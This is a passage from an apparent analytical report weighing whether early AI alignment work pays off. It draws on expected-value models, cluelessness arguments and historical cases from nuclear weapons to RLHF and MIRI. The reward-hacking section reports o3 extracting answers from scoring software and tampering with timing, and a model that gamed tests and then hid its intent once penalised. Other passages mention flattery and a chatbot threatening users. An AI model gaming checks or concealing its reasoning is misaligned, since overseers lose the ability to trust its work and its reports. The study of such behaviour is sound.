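Someone who accepts the top row should expect much more safety work to duplicate what others would have done than someone who accepts the bottom row. They should expect this of most safety work, and so should look for tasks that others will neglect. The remaining risk is ten percentage points in both cases, which is why a commenter on the interviews warned readers not to take the optimists to mean that nobody else needs to worry. Christiano thought that a concerted effort by longtermists could cut his 10% estimate to 5%. If that took 1,000 careers, the average career would lower the probability by 1 in 20,000.

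Much depends on whether researchers solve the problems they find or only cover up the symptoms. Bergal had the impression that MIRI researchers expected people to patch a faulty system and release it again, while the optimists expected them to stop and fix the underlying problem. Gleave was only partly optimistic. He compared AI unfavourably with aeronautical engineering and thought the field had become almost obsessed with flashy results, so he did not expect it to solve every safety problem as far ahead as he would like.

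The Hugging Face attack is the kind of smaller failure that Shah expected to see first. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable". If he is right, ordinary development still failed to prevent this one at a leading company. Evidence that companies now fix the underlying faults would help the optimists most, but a single incident cannot provide it.

The money and time that safety adds to a project also matter. Shlegeris thought the builders of AGI would be more than 50% likely to use an alignment solution that was easy to understand and added only 10% to the cost. He was far more worried that a safe system might take three years longer to build than an unsafe one. A student pointed out that software companies promise good security and then neglect it. Work that makes a safe system cheaper can therefore improve safety beyond what the companies would achieve anyway, even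 if everyone at them wants to be safe.

### How long early work lasts

Shlegeris thought most of the ways he imagined his research helping were very unlikely to work if AGI was more than 50 years away. He said it is especially hard to improve a single event 50 years in the future, and that he would rethink his life plans if he learned that AGI would not come before then. He was doing safety research full-time, so he had no motive to exaggerate the difficulty.

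In a simple model of fading, an influence loses a fixed fraction d of its remaining force each year, so after t years it keeps (1 − d)^t of its original force.

| Yearly loss | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.2% |

If early work loses 5% of its effect each year, about 21% remains after 30 years, so the vision researcher would have to divide its value by nearly five if nothing else changed. That is a large discount, but no larger than others she might apply.

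Assuming that all early work loses influence at the same rate probably exaggerates the loss over long periods, because some work fades much faster than the rest. Suppose half of early work loses 10% of its influence a year and the other half loses 1%. After 30 years, 39% of the total influence would remain. If all of it faded at the average rate of 5.5%, only 18% would remain. Most of what survives comes from the durable half, so a person who can tell which work will last should choose it. Even without knowing which work will last, people should expect more to survive than the average rate implies.

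These figures concern whether early work lasts until the transition. Anyone who cares about the far future also has to ask whether a better transition would still matter thousands of years later. The philosopher Christian Tarsney built a model of this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). He compares a project to improve the far future with one that spends the same money on people alive today. The far-future project tries to put the world into a better state, such as one in which civilisation survives the next thousand years. In slightly simplified notation, its expected value is

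EV = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where the integral runs from now until the universe can no longer support civilisation, and

- p is how much the project raises the chance of the better state;
- v(t) is how much better that state is than the alternative, per year, at time t;
- r is the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference.

Later events unrelated to a project could cancel its effect on the far future. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events". For example, a project might save a civilisation that a later catastrophe destroys. Or, if humans had died out without the project, another intelligent species might have evolved and built a civilisation anyway.

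In one version of the model, v stays constant and the expected value is about pv/r. This version counts 20 years of benefit if r is 5% a year, and 10,000 years if r is 0.01% a year. In the other version, civilisation begins to settle other star systems at some future date. The value then also depends on that date, the speed of settlement, the density of stars and the value of each settled system. The settled volume grows with the cube of time. If settlement began at once and stars were evenly spread, the value from the settled systems would therefore be proportional to 1/r⁴, so a rate ten times lower would make it 10,000 times larger.

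With cautious values for the other variables, Tarsney finds that the far-future project does better in the settlement version if r is below roughly one in ten thousand a year. In the constant version, r must be far lower. Nobody knows r, but averaging over its possible values favours the far-future project, because cases with a very low r contribute enormous value. Tarsney concludes that the project looks clearly better to someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the facts, this is only because of tiny probabilities of vast payoffs.

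The vision researcher could accept all of this and still think p is close to zero, because Tarsney's model takes p as an input. The model shows how a lasting outcome could compensate for a small p, but it provides no evidence that early work changes the probability at all.

Influence tends to last when reversing a choice is harder than living with it. George Stephenson's railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches is still the most common in the world. The US Constitution, drafted in 1787, gives each state two senators and makes it almost impossible to take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Technical standards for AI and the founding rules of a regulator might last in the same way. An institution can also replace its ideas as they become outdated, so it may outlast its founders' research.

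But bad choices can last as long as good ones. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's wide railway gauge did better than Stephenson's narrower one in official trials in 1845, but it still lost, largely because Britain already had far more track in Stephenson's gauge. People who set a standard for AI decades in advance might entrench the wrong one, and the longer it lasted, the more damage it would do.

### Help or harm

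If nobody can tell whether early work will help or harm, the size and duration of its effects give no reason to do it. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds in *Cluelessness* (2016).

Simple cluelessness arises with almost any action. If you help someone across a road, you delay a driver by a few seconds, which may slightly change when his next child is conceived and therefore which child is born. That child's descendants may do great good or great harm. But you have no more reason to expect harm from helping than from walking past, so the unknown effects cancel out and you can decide based on the effects you can foresee.

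Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. It arises when a person has some reason to think that an action will have much better long-run effects than the alternative, some reason to think that it will have much worse ones, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's examples include charities that save lives. Saving lives may change the size of a population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good in the long run and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

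Early work on AI safety is a plausible case of complex cluelessness, because people in the debate have described several ways it could backfire. A student at Shlegeris's talk said that safety researchers might discover something that helps others build more capable AI. Another worried that a movement that starts too early and fizzles out will be harder to restart. Hanson thought that thousands of enthusiasts would predict doom without the researchers' nuance, and that people would stop believing arguments about AI risk when doom failed to arrive. Shlegeris reported that some people blamed MIRI for this kind of damage. All of these effects are possible, but nobody has measured their size.

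One can represent such a state of mind with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In the first worked example of the formula, the vision researcher's sum over all the periods was 0.0248, and e was 0.001. If she now thinks e could reasonably be anything from −0.0005 to 0.001, her career might do anything from raising the chance of disaster by one in 80,000 to lowering it by one in 40,000. She could take the midpoint, which is positive, but she may see no good reason to prefer it to any other value in the range.

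Complex cluelessness takes away a reason for her to move to alignment without giving her a reason to stay in computer vision. Better face recognition also has long-run effects that nobody can predict, and some of them might be very bad. She would have to decide on other grounds, such as the effects she can foresee or which work she enjoys.

Cluelessness also comes in degrees. Recording how AI systems fail, or training people to review evidence, seems to have fewer ways to backfire than publishing a method that makes AI more capable. In a later talk, Greaves expressed some sympathy for responding to cluelessness by working directly on the far future, because the intended effects there may be large and predictable enough to outweigh any others. This response will not persuade someone who doubts that anyone can reliably influence the far future.

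Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that the harm from safety measures may be predictable. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. They apply the same pattern to AI, using four premises:

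- An AI safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues exempt familiar precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel does not become more dangerous over time. They present the argument partly as a puzzle, where reasoning that seems sound leads to a very implausible conclusion.

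Optimists reply that failure is not certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible regulators, programmers and shutdown devices. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, like hitting an ever smaller part of a dartboard, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without precision. They also argue that even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, random fluctuations would eventually put danger ahead.

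The argument can hold even if failure is not certain. Suppose that without safety measures AI fails early and kills 10,000 people, and that with them it might fail later and kill a million. The measures then reduce expected deaths only if the chance of the later failure is below 1%.

Another reply is that people can limit the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is harder than causing it. They add that such measures may also spread out the possible times of failure, which makes things worse if damage grows steeply with a system's power. For example, if damage equals the square of power, a failure that is sure to happen at power 10 does 100 units of damage, while equal chances of failure at 5 and at 15 do 125 on average. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and soften them, like handles fixed along a climber's rock face, and that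 these could be a great idea.

The most damaging reply is that an early AI failure is preferable only if it makes later ones less likely or less severe. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who will attack a village, then a town, then a city, when you can save only the village. Saving it means that the first successful attack is the larger one on the town, but it is obviously the right thing to do. Similarly, if AI developers carry on as before after an early failure, the 10,000 early deaths come on top of the million later ones. Anyone who prefers the early failure has to think that people will learn from it or stop, and if they can do that, a later catastrophe is no longer certain. Cappelen and colleagues agree that such cases need careful judgement, and add that AI which seems safe may attract more money and so bring disaster sooner.

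Their argument therefore counts against measures that keep a dangerous project going without making its eventual failure less severe, such as a company training a model to hide its faults. The argument counts much less against research on whether a project is safe enough to continue. They also mention bans on certain research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow from their conclusion, and preparing those policies would be early work.

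### Which claims are enough on their own

A single claim can defeat the case for early work only if it brings one factor in the formula close to zero in every period or makes e negative. The claim that there is no system to test would do this for technical research if it were strictly true, but it never ruled out building institutions, and it now depends on language models being a dead end. Early work is also pointless if no serious problem will arise, but someone who believes this doubts the danger, not whether early work can influence the transition. Complete cluelessness about the effects of our actions would remove the altruistic case for early work, but also the case for most alternatives. If all four premises of the argument about the climber held, the safety measures they cover would do more harm than good.

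Unless held in an extreme form, the claims that others will fix the problem and that effects fade imply that early work is less valuable, not that it is worthless. An effect that shrinks by 5% a year falls to 0.6% of its original size after a century, so fading could be a nearly decisive objection if the transition is very distant, but not if it comes in the 2040s. Moderate doubts can also combine to remove most of the value. If the lack of a system to test halves the value of some research, others would do five-sixths of it anyway, and 21% of its effect lasts until the transition, less than 2% of the original value remains.

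## How early preparation has fared, in AI and elsewhere

People have prepared for distant dangers before, so we can check the vision researcher's doubt against history. An early effort counts as a success if people did the work years before the danger arrived, someone used it when it mattered, and nobody else would have done it in time. The second criterion corresponds to relevance in the formula and the third to additionality. An effort can meet all three criteria and still do harm, so we need to consider its sign separately.

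Nobody can yet apply the second criterion fully to AI, because the transition has not happened. So far, early AI work can at most have proved useful in systems built five or ten years later.

### Remembered successes

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes. People who think it feasible cite old forecasts that now look prescient, and those who think it hopeless cite famous failures. Arguments about early preparation have the same weakness.

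Lists of past efforts to prepare early can badly mislead readers about how often such efforts succeed. Suppose that 1,000 groups prepare for distant dangers and 20 of them succeed. If historians record half of the successes and 1% of the failures, they will record about ten of each, and their readers would put the success rate at about 50% when it was 2%. There is also an opposite bias, because a quietly prevented disaster leaves historians little to write about.

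The best protection is to decide what kind of case to look for before looking. Alexander Berger of GiveWell did this when he named six features that made work on AI risk seem unpromising to him:

- the danger is unlike earlier ones;
- few highly regarded scientists are worried;
- predicting it takes complicated reasoning;
- the remedy is of little use for anything else;
- people get little feedback on whether they are making progress;
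- they start at least 15 years ahead.

If few successful efforts had these features, the reason could be that such efforts fail or that few people attempt them. Only the first explanation would support the vision researcher's view.

### Nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA

MIRI commissioned Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys, to study two well-known cases of early preparation. Her results were mostly discouraging. They are more credible than favorable results would have been, because MIRI had an interest in finding that early work succeeds.

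In the early 1930s, before anyone had discovered fission, the physicist Leó Szilárd realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and could produce a bomb. Most other physicists took no interest for at least five years. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's conclusions, credits him with several important and correct predictions, but his attempts to act on them were less successful.

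| Effort | Years before the first bomb | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secret patent on the chain reaction, 1934 | 11 | Neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the military's attention |
| Campaign to withhold nuclear research from publication, 1939–40 | 5 to 6 | Kept many sensitive results out of print, but could not stop a crucial French paper |
| Letter to President Roosevelt with Einstein, 1939 | 6 | Led to a committee that does not appear to have caused the later acceleration |

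Of the three, only the patent came more than a decade ahead, and it achieved the least. Szilárd's request to keep it secret was turned down by the British War Office but accepted by the Admiralty in 1936. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the patent was not very useful except in keeping Szilárd interested in the subject.

Szilárd's campaign to keep fission research secret comes closest to meeting the three criteria. He was its leading advocate in the United States, so it would probably have been weaker without him. But the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and its publication prompted several countries to start weapons programmes. MIRI concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German programme in expectation, though this may not have mattered much, because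 Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

People disagree about whether the letter to Roosevelt did harm. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on lessons for AI, argues that the letter mainly sped up a dangerous development, and notes that Einstein came to see his part in it as the greatest mistake of his life. If Grace is right that the committee did not cause the later acceleration, the letter did much less harm than Einstein feared and much less good than Szilárd hoped.

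Szilárd's case counts against the claim that nobody can see a new danger coming. He saw this one unusually clearly but still struggled to turn his foresight into influence, as the vision researcher would expect.

Grace's other case was the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, California. Three years earlier, Paul Berg's group at Stanford had joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to other DNA and planned to put the result into a common gut bacterium. Berg stopped after colleagues raised concerns. Easier methods of joining DNA then spread, and in July 1974 a committee he chaired called for a pause on some experiments. Scientists everywhere observed the pause. The conference ended it and proposed safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of its funding.

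Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that participants at the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA, which is often cited as a model of foresight, paid almost no attention to distant risks. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said they spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with experiments that were already possible. The conference is therefore not an example of early preparation for a distant risk. It also averted no disaster, since the organisms that participants feared turned out to pose almost no danger.

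Asilomar is better evidence for Robin Hanson's view that people can wait for a visible warning and then move quickly. The scientists went from a worrying experiment to working rules in about three years. It helped that respected scientists led the effort and that the field was small, which AI in 2026 is not. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists both conditions among those that make such efforts more likely, and finds only six historical cases that resemble AI development.

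Grace also asked whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. They improved general laboratory safety, which had suffered as scientists with no training in handling microbes rushed into the field. But suppose organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. This halves the harm if each escape gives people a stomach ache, but only delays the disaster by about a month if the first escape destroys civilisation. Many AI safety measures have the same limitation.

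The rules lasted in some form for decades, and scientists relaxed them as evidence of safety came in. This counts against the argument that early work always fades, at least for institutions that can revise their own rules.

### A wider search

AI Impacts searched for more cases with Berger's features. Its list, *Examples of early action on risks*, has only four entries. Three are Szilárd's efforts, and the fourth is H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined nuclear weapons three decades before they were built, though Wells may not have meant it to prevent anything. AI Impacts rated how well each case fits the description but did not record whether it succeeded.

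For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of some 20 possible cases of prescient action and scored them out of ten, giving most weight to how early people acted and how little feedback they had. The average score was 5.6. No case scored higher than Szilárd's 7.24, but the scores were so uncertain that more than half of the cases might have scored higher than his on closer study.

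Several famous cases are poor evidence that early preparation works. Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol responded to harm that was already happening. Programmers could fix the year 2000 problem without starting long beforehand. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* warned of a future disaster, but its predictions were badly wrong.

Antibiotic resistance scored highest among the new cases, at 7.11. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin could make microbes resistant to it. Doctors had already reported resistant staphylococci in patients by 1942, although AI Impacts says his warning came more than 20 years before the first documented cases of penicillin-resistant bacteria. People went on to overuse antibiotics despite the warning.

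Work on codes that quantum computers cannot break is a better candidate, and the only example Shlegeris could think of. Korzekwa gave a software project in this area 6.8 and could not find enough information to score a 2006 conference. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the codes in common use. The later history is encouraging, because the US standards agency NIST published its first replacements in August 2024, before anyone had built a machine large enough to break the old codes. The early start also gave researchers time to find weak candidates. In 2022 two researchers broke one that had survived years of scrutiny, in about an hour on a single processor core.

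This work meets the first criterion and has begun to meet the second. The third is harder to judge, because governments and banks have strong reasons to protect their secrets and would surely have paid for new codes eventually. Cryptography is also an easier case than AI because, as the student reminded Shlegeris, the cryptographers knew fairly precisely what they were preparing for.

The historical cases differed from AI most in how much people could learn along the way. Even Switzerland, which prepared mountain fortifications against an invasion that never came, could watch other countries' wars to see which defences worked. AI Impacts offers two readings of this difference. Either feedback is more common than people expect, and people working on AI will get it too, or AI is a rare exception. The first reading has gained support since 2020, because researchers can now test safety methods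 on language models. The second may still be right for failures that appear only in systems too capable to contain.

### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

Early work also depends on forecasts, at least for choosing which problem to work on. Muehlhauser tried to measure how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He looked for existing studies, considered checking old forecasts himself, and commissioned a new analysis from researchers who had done a similar one. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of these efforts.

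Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might or might not include a chess computer. Others were precise but hard to check because nobody had collected the right statistics. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so there is no way to tell a confident error from a reasonable long shot. They usually had little incentive to be accurate. Studies seldom included a simple method for comparison, such as extending a trend, and few could show what made some forecasters better than others. Even good results might not carry over to the kinds of forecasts funders make.

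Some precise forecasts turned out fairly well. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and a forecaster who can project it 20 years ahead may still be unable to predict when someone will invent a new kind of machine.

People often cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research as proof that experts predict little better than chance beyond five years. Muehlhauser points out that accuracy fell less towards chance over that period than he had expected, and that only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published his main results in 2005. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts of up to 25 years that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes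 to national borders. So expertise can help over decades on some questions, though the study deliberately chose things that change slowly.

This record doesn't strongly support either side. Existing measurements don't justify a sceptic's claim that nobody can forecast 20 years ahead, or a funder's certainty of having picked the right problem.

### Learning from human feedback

The most widely used product of early alignment work is a method for teaching a machine what people want by asking them to compare examples of its behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. They explicitly connected the work to the worry that AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from human values.

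Their system shows a person two video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asks which is better. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict the answers. It gives each moment a score, adds up the scores in each clip to get totals R₁ and R₂, and estimates the chance that the person prefers the first clip as

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the reward model's total for the first option is higher by one, the chance that a person prefers that option is about 73%. The system then practises until it gets a high score from the reward model, while people continue to supply new comparisons. People had to judge less than 1% of its behaviour. With about an hour of human time, the method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to specify as a formula.

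In 2019, OpenAI began applying a 2017 method for training models with human feedback to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and human feedback became a standard part of building chat models. Within about six years of the 2017 work, hundreds of millions of people were using models that relied on it.

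However, someone else would probably have done this work eventually. Christiano and colleagues describe a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, going back to at least 2009, and say their basic approach was the same as one from 2012. Their contribution was to make it work with modern neural networks and on much harder tasks.

Participants in a 2023 discussion on the Alignment Forum disagreed about how soon AI companies would have developed the training method behind ChatGPT without the early work on it. A critic of that work said that no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had built such a training system before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. A defender replied that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT specialised in reinforcement learning and would have tried this or something equally good anyway. The critic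 then cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for threatening its users in February 2023, as an example of what happens without the method, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

They also disputed whether the work had sped up AI, though their estimates were closer than their rhetoric suggested. The critic thought ChatGPT had brought in about $10 billion of extra investment. The defender noted that this was an increase of 2–5% if total investment was between $200 billion and $500 billion, and guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because more of the new money would go directly towards AGI. The critic also credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which implies that the method itself brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

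These figures all rest on little data. A few weeks would matter little unless people would have used them to make unusually fast progress on safety. The critic was more worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, which could make careful development and regulation harder. Another participant replied that big companies sometimes welcome regulation because it hampers smaller rivals, and that sudden progress might lead the public to demand regulation.

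The defender also conceded that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, had not worked well on models as large as GPT-3 and seemed to work only on later ones. The defender had expected them to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the methods turned out to need. This supports the case for waiting, because researchers could have left these methods until the models were ready and spent the intervening years on things that worked at a smaller scale.

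Human feedback has not solved the alignment problem. When OpenAI announced its 2017 work on learning from human feedback, it described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) notes that researchers had been demonstrating such problems for years. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' approval.

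By the three criteria, the method was about five years early, people clearly used it, and it made a modest difference beyond what would have happened anyway. This case refutes the claim that nobody can do useful alignment work before seeing the final system. It is much weaker evidence about work done 30 years ahead, and it supports the sceptics who expect ordinary development to supply what companies need.

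### Reward hacking

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which tried to turn worries about advanced AI into problems that machine-learning researchers could work on. Open Philanthropy had consulted Steinhardt a year earlier. The paper described five problems, including how to stop a system from causing damage as a side effect and how to supervise it when people have limited time to check its work.

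Another of the five was reward hacking. A cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess might close its eyes, or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. The paper explained that such failures might become more common as systems grew more capable, because they could find subtler flaws in their rewards. By the end of that year OpenAI had a real example, in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled, hitting targets for points, and never finished the race.

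Frontier language models now cheat on tasks that matter to the people who use them. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer and returned that, then interfered with the timing. On a larger set of more general tasks, it cheated in under 1% of runs. METR suspected that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see how they would be scored. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this behaviour, and it answered no every time.

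OpenAI reported that year that one of its models, while learning to program, found ways to make tests pass without writing working code, and often stated the plan in its reasoning. When OpenAI penalised it for such thoughts, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. Some agents in Chen and colleagues' 2026 study also cheated, so a system can hack its reward even while doing safety research.

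*Concrete Problems* meets the first criterion by nine or ten years. The problem it described persisted through the change from game-playing programs to language models, as Scott Alexander had predicted for problems that do not depend on a machine's design. This is the best evidence against the argument that later researchers will find that early work addressed the wrong problems.

The paper's record of practical use is mixed. Researchers at the leading laboratories recognized the cheating and had a name for it, but most of the paper's suggested remedies were brief sketches, and none has stopped frontier models from cheating. It is also doubtful that the paper made much difference. Engineers would have noticed a model that faked its test results even if nobody had described the problem in 2016, and people had seen learning programs exploit badly chosen rewards since at least the 1990s. The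 vision researcher could reasonably say that she expected only a good description of a problem that others still have to solve.

### Mathematical foundations

MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded under another name in 2000, made a far more ambitious bet. By 2014 it had a technical agenda for understanding highly capable agents in general. Its researchers wanted to know how an ideal agent should reason about mathematical facts it has not yet proved, how it should make decisions when other agents can predict it, and how to build an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off.

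MIRI defended its abstract approach to alignment with an example from chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, nearly half a century before a computer beat the world champion. Nobody could run Shannon's ideal program, but it made clear what practical programs had to approximate. MIRI hoped to do the same for alignment. In 2016 it published a notable result, a procedure that assigns sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improves them over time, though it is much too slow to use in practice.

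In 2018 MIRI announced that it had begun new lines of research that involved more programming, and that it would keep most of the results private in case they helped others build more capable AI. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the organisation, wrote that this push had largely failed, in that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In January 2024 MIRI said that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now thought that the alignment field was very unlikely to make enough progress in time, and that the best hope was for governments to halt the development of more capable systems. The team working on mathematical foundations left later that year.

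MIRI's explanation is that progress was too slow for the time left, but many others say it studied the wrong problem. Interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) often criticised MIRI for various reasons, though nobody from MIRI was available to respond. One difficulty is that MIRI studied agents with explicit goals and rules for reasoning, while companies built systems whose goals and reasoning emerge from training and are hard to read. Ord called this kind of mismatch nearsightedness.

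MIRI's research programme easily meets the first criterion, and it meets the third better than any other AI case because almost nobody else would have done this research. Its mathematics has so far failed the second, but some of its concepts spread. For example, people at AI companies still use MIRI's word "corrigible" for a system that accepts correction. MIRI also drew many people into the field, which Ord would count as growth.

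Work on human feedback and MIRI's research fell short in opposite ways. The human feedback work was close to current practice and found users quickly, but others had good reasons to do it too. Few others were working on MIRI's subject, which was far from current practice, and few people used the results. If these cases are typical, there tends to be a trade-off between doing relevant work and doing work that others wouldn't do anyway, and early work will rarely achieve both. Two cases cannot establish such a pattern, but it would explain why clear successes are so hard to find.

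A handful of researchers worked on the problem for about a decade, and MIRI's defenders can argue that a field that had started earlier with many more people might have got further. That is possible, but the supporters of any failed research programme could say the same.

### Warnings that inspired laboratories

Early warnings about AI probably had their largest effect through the companies that people founded after hearing them. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis and spoken at a MIRI conference. He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of their first major investors, through the same conference series. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before helping to found OpenAI in 2015. In an email to Musk that year, later released in court, Altman wrote that humanity almost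 certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In 2021 a group that wanted more emphasis on safety left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. The history broadly supports this claim, though Altman was needling a critic and had reason to exaggerate.

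These warnings came years ahead and people acted on them, but how much they changed is uncertain. Neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, and Google and others would have invested heavily in them even without Bostrom or Yudkowsky. But few companies in 2010 or 2015 made general AI their stated goal, and the laboratories that did went on to build many of the most capable systems. Without the warnings, the timing and the leading companies would probably have been different.

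People still dispute whether founding these AI laboratories did good. Supporters can say that if someone was going to build human-level AI, it is better that the leading builders took the danger seriously, employed alignment researchers and published their findings. The 2017 paper on human feedback came from two of these laboratories. Critics answer that each new laboratory added a competitor, and that people who founded one to stop a rival from winning helped create the race they feared. Szilárd followed the same reasoning in his letter to Roosevelt, which urged America to pursue a bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first.

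This is the hardest of the four AI cases to reconcile with the view that nobody can influence a distant transition, because a few writers and a small non-profit seem to have affected who builds advanced AI and perhaps how soon. It is also the strongest historical support for sceptics who say early work is as likely to harm as to help. Yudkowsky himself has said that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances because it ended what he saw as the beginnings of cooperation between developers.

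## When a small change in probability is worth working for

Working on alignment decades ahead could be worth doing even if it will probably change nothing. Few of the people who prepared early for a distant danger changed what happened. But most smoke alarms never save anyone either, and people buy them because they are cheap and a fire can kill a whole family. Whether the same reasoning applies to early work on AI depends on how small the chance of success is, how bad a disaster would be, and whether it makes sense to multiply the two.

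### Three probabilities

People who argue about AI risk often quote a probability without making clear which event it refers to. It may be the chance that a disaster happens, which is what respondents to the AI Impacts surveys estimate. It may be the chance that a whole field of researchers averts a disaster that would otherwise have happened. Or it may be the chance that one person's work does so, which is the only one of the three that is usually tiny.

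Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if nobody works on alignment, and that alignment researchers together would prevent one in ten such disasters. Their work then lowers the chance by one percentage point, to 9%. If 5,000 people spend their careers on it, the average career lowers the chance by one in 500,000.

The probability of extinction is different from the amount by which one worker can reduce it. Critics who accuse altruists of chasing a one-in-a-million risk confuse the two, because that figure describes one worker's contribution and not the size of the danger. Enthusiasts who think a 10% chance of extinction must be worth a career also confuse them. They assume that one worker can do enough about a large danger, which skips the steps that the vision researcher doubts.

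If returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, the next person to join a field adds less than the average member. Suppose that each doubling of the field removes 5% of the remaining risk, and that the risk is now 10%. If the field has 1,000 people, one more lowers the risk by about one in 140,000. If it has 10,000, one more lowers the risk by about one in 1.4 million.

### A career of research against a career of giving

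In the example about distance, the formula's sum over all periods was 0.0335 for the moderate and 0.0071 for the sceptic, who thought an early transition much less likely. Now suppose that a career of relevant and additional work would lower the chance of disaster by one in 10,000 (e = 0.0001), a tenth of the effect assumed in that example, and that the disaster would kill everyone alive, roughly 8 billion people.

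The vision researcher could instead stay in her field and give money away. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates that its recommended programmes saved a life for between $3,500 and $5,500 in 2022–2024, depending on the charity. At $4,500 a life, someone who gives $20,000 a year for 40 years saves about 180 people. Someone with a very high salary who gives $100,000 a year saves about 890.

| | Moderate | Sceptic |
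|---|---|---|
| Shift from one career, if e is 1 in 10,000 | 3.4 in a million | 0.7 in a million |
| Expected lives saved among 8 billion people | 27,000 | 5,700 |
| Value of e at which giving $20,000 a year does as much good | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 320,000 |
| Value of e at which giving $100,000 a year does as much good | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 64,000 |

If e is one in 10,000, research does better than either level of giving, even on the sceptic's dates. It would still do better if the smaller donor gave to vitamin A supplements, which GiveWell estimates save a life for as little as $1,000 in some places, so that $800,000 would save 800 people. Two people can therefore disagree almost fivefold about the facts and still reach the same conclusion. For the smaller donor, the disagreement matters only if e is between one in 1.5 million and one in 320,000, where research does better than giving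 on the moderate's dates but worse on the sceptic's.

The conclusion is more vulnerable to doubts about e. On the sceptic's dates, the smaller donor does more good than the researcher if e is less than 1/32 of the assumed value, and nobody knows e to within a factor of 32. GiveWell can cite large randomised trials, but the one in 10,000 is invented, and any replacement would rest mainly on judgement.

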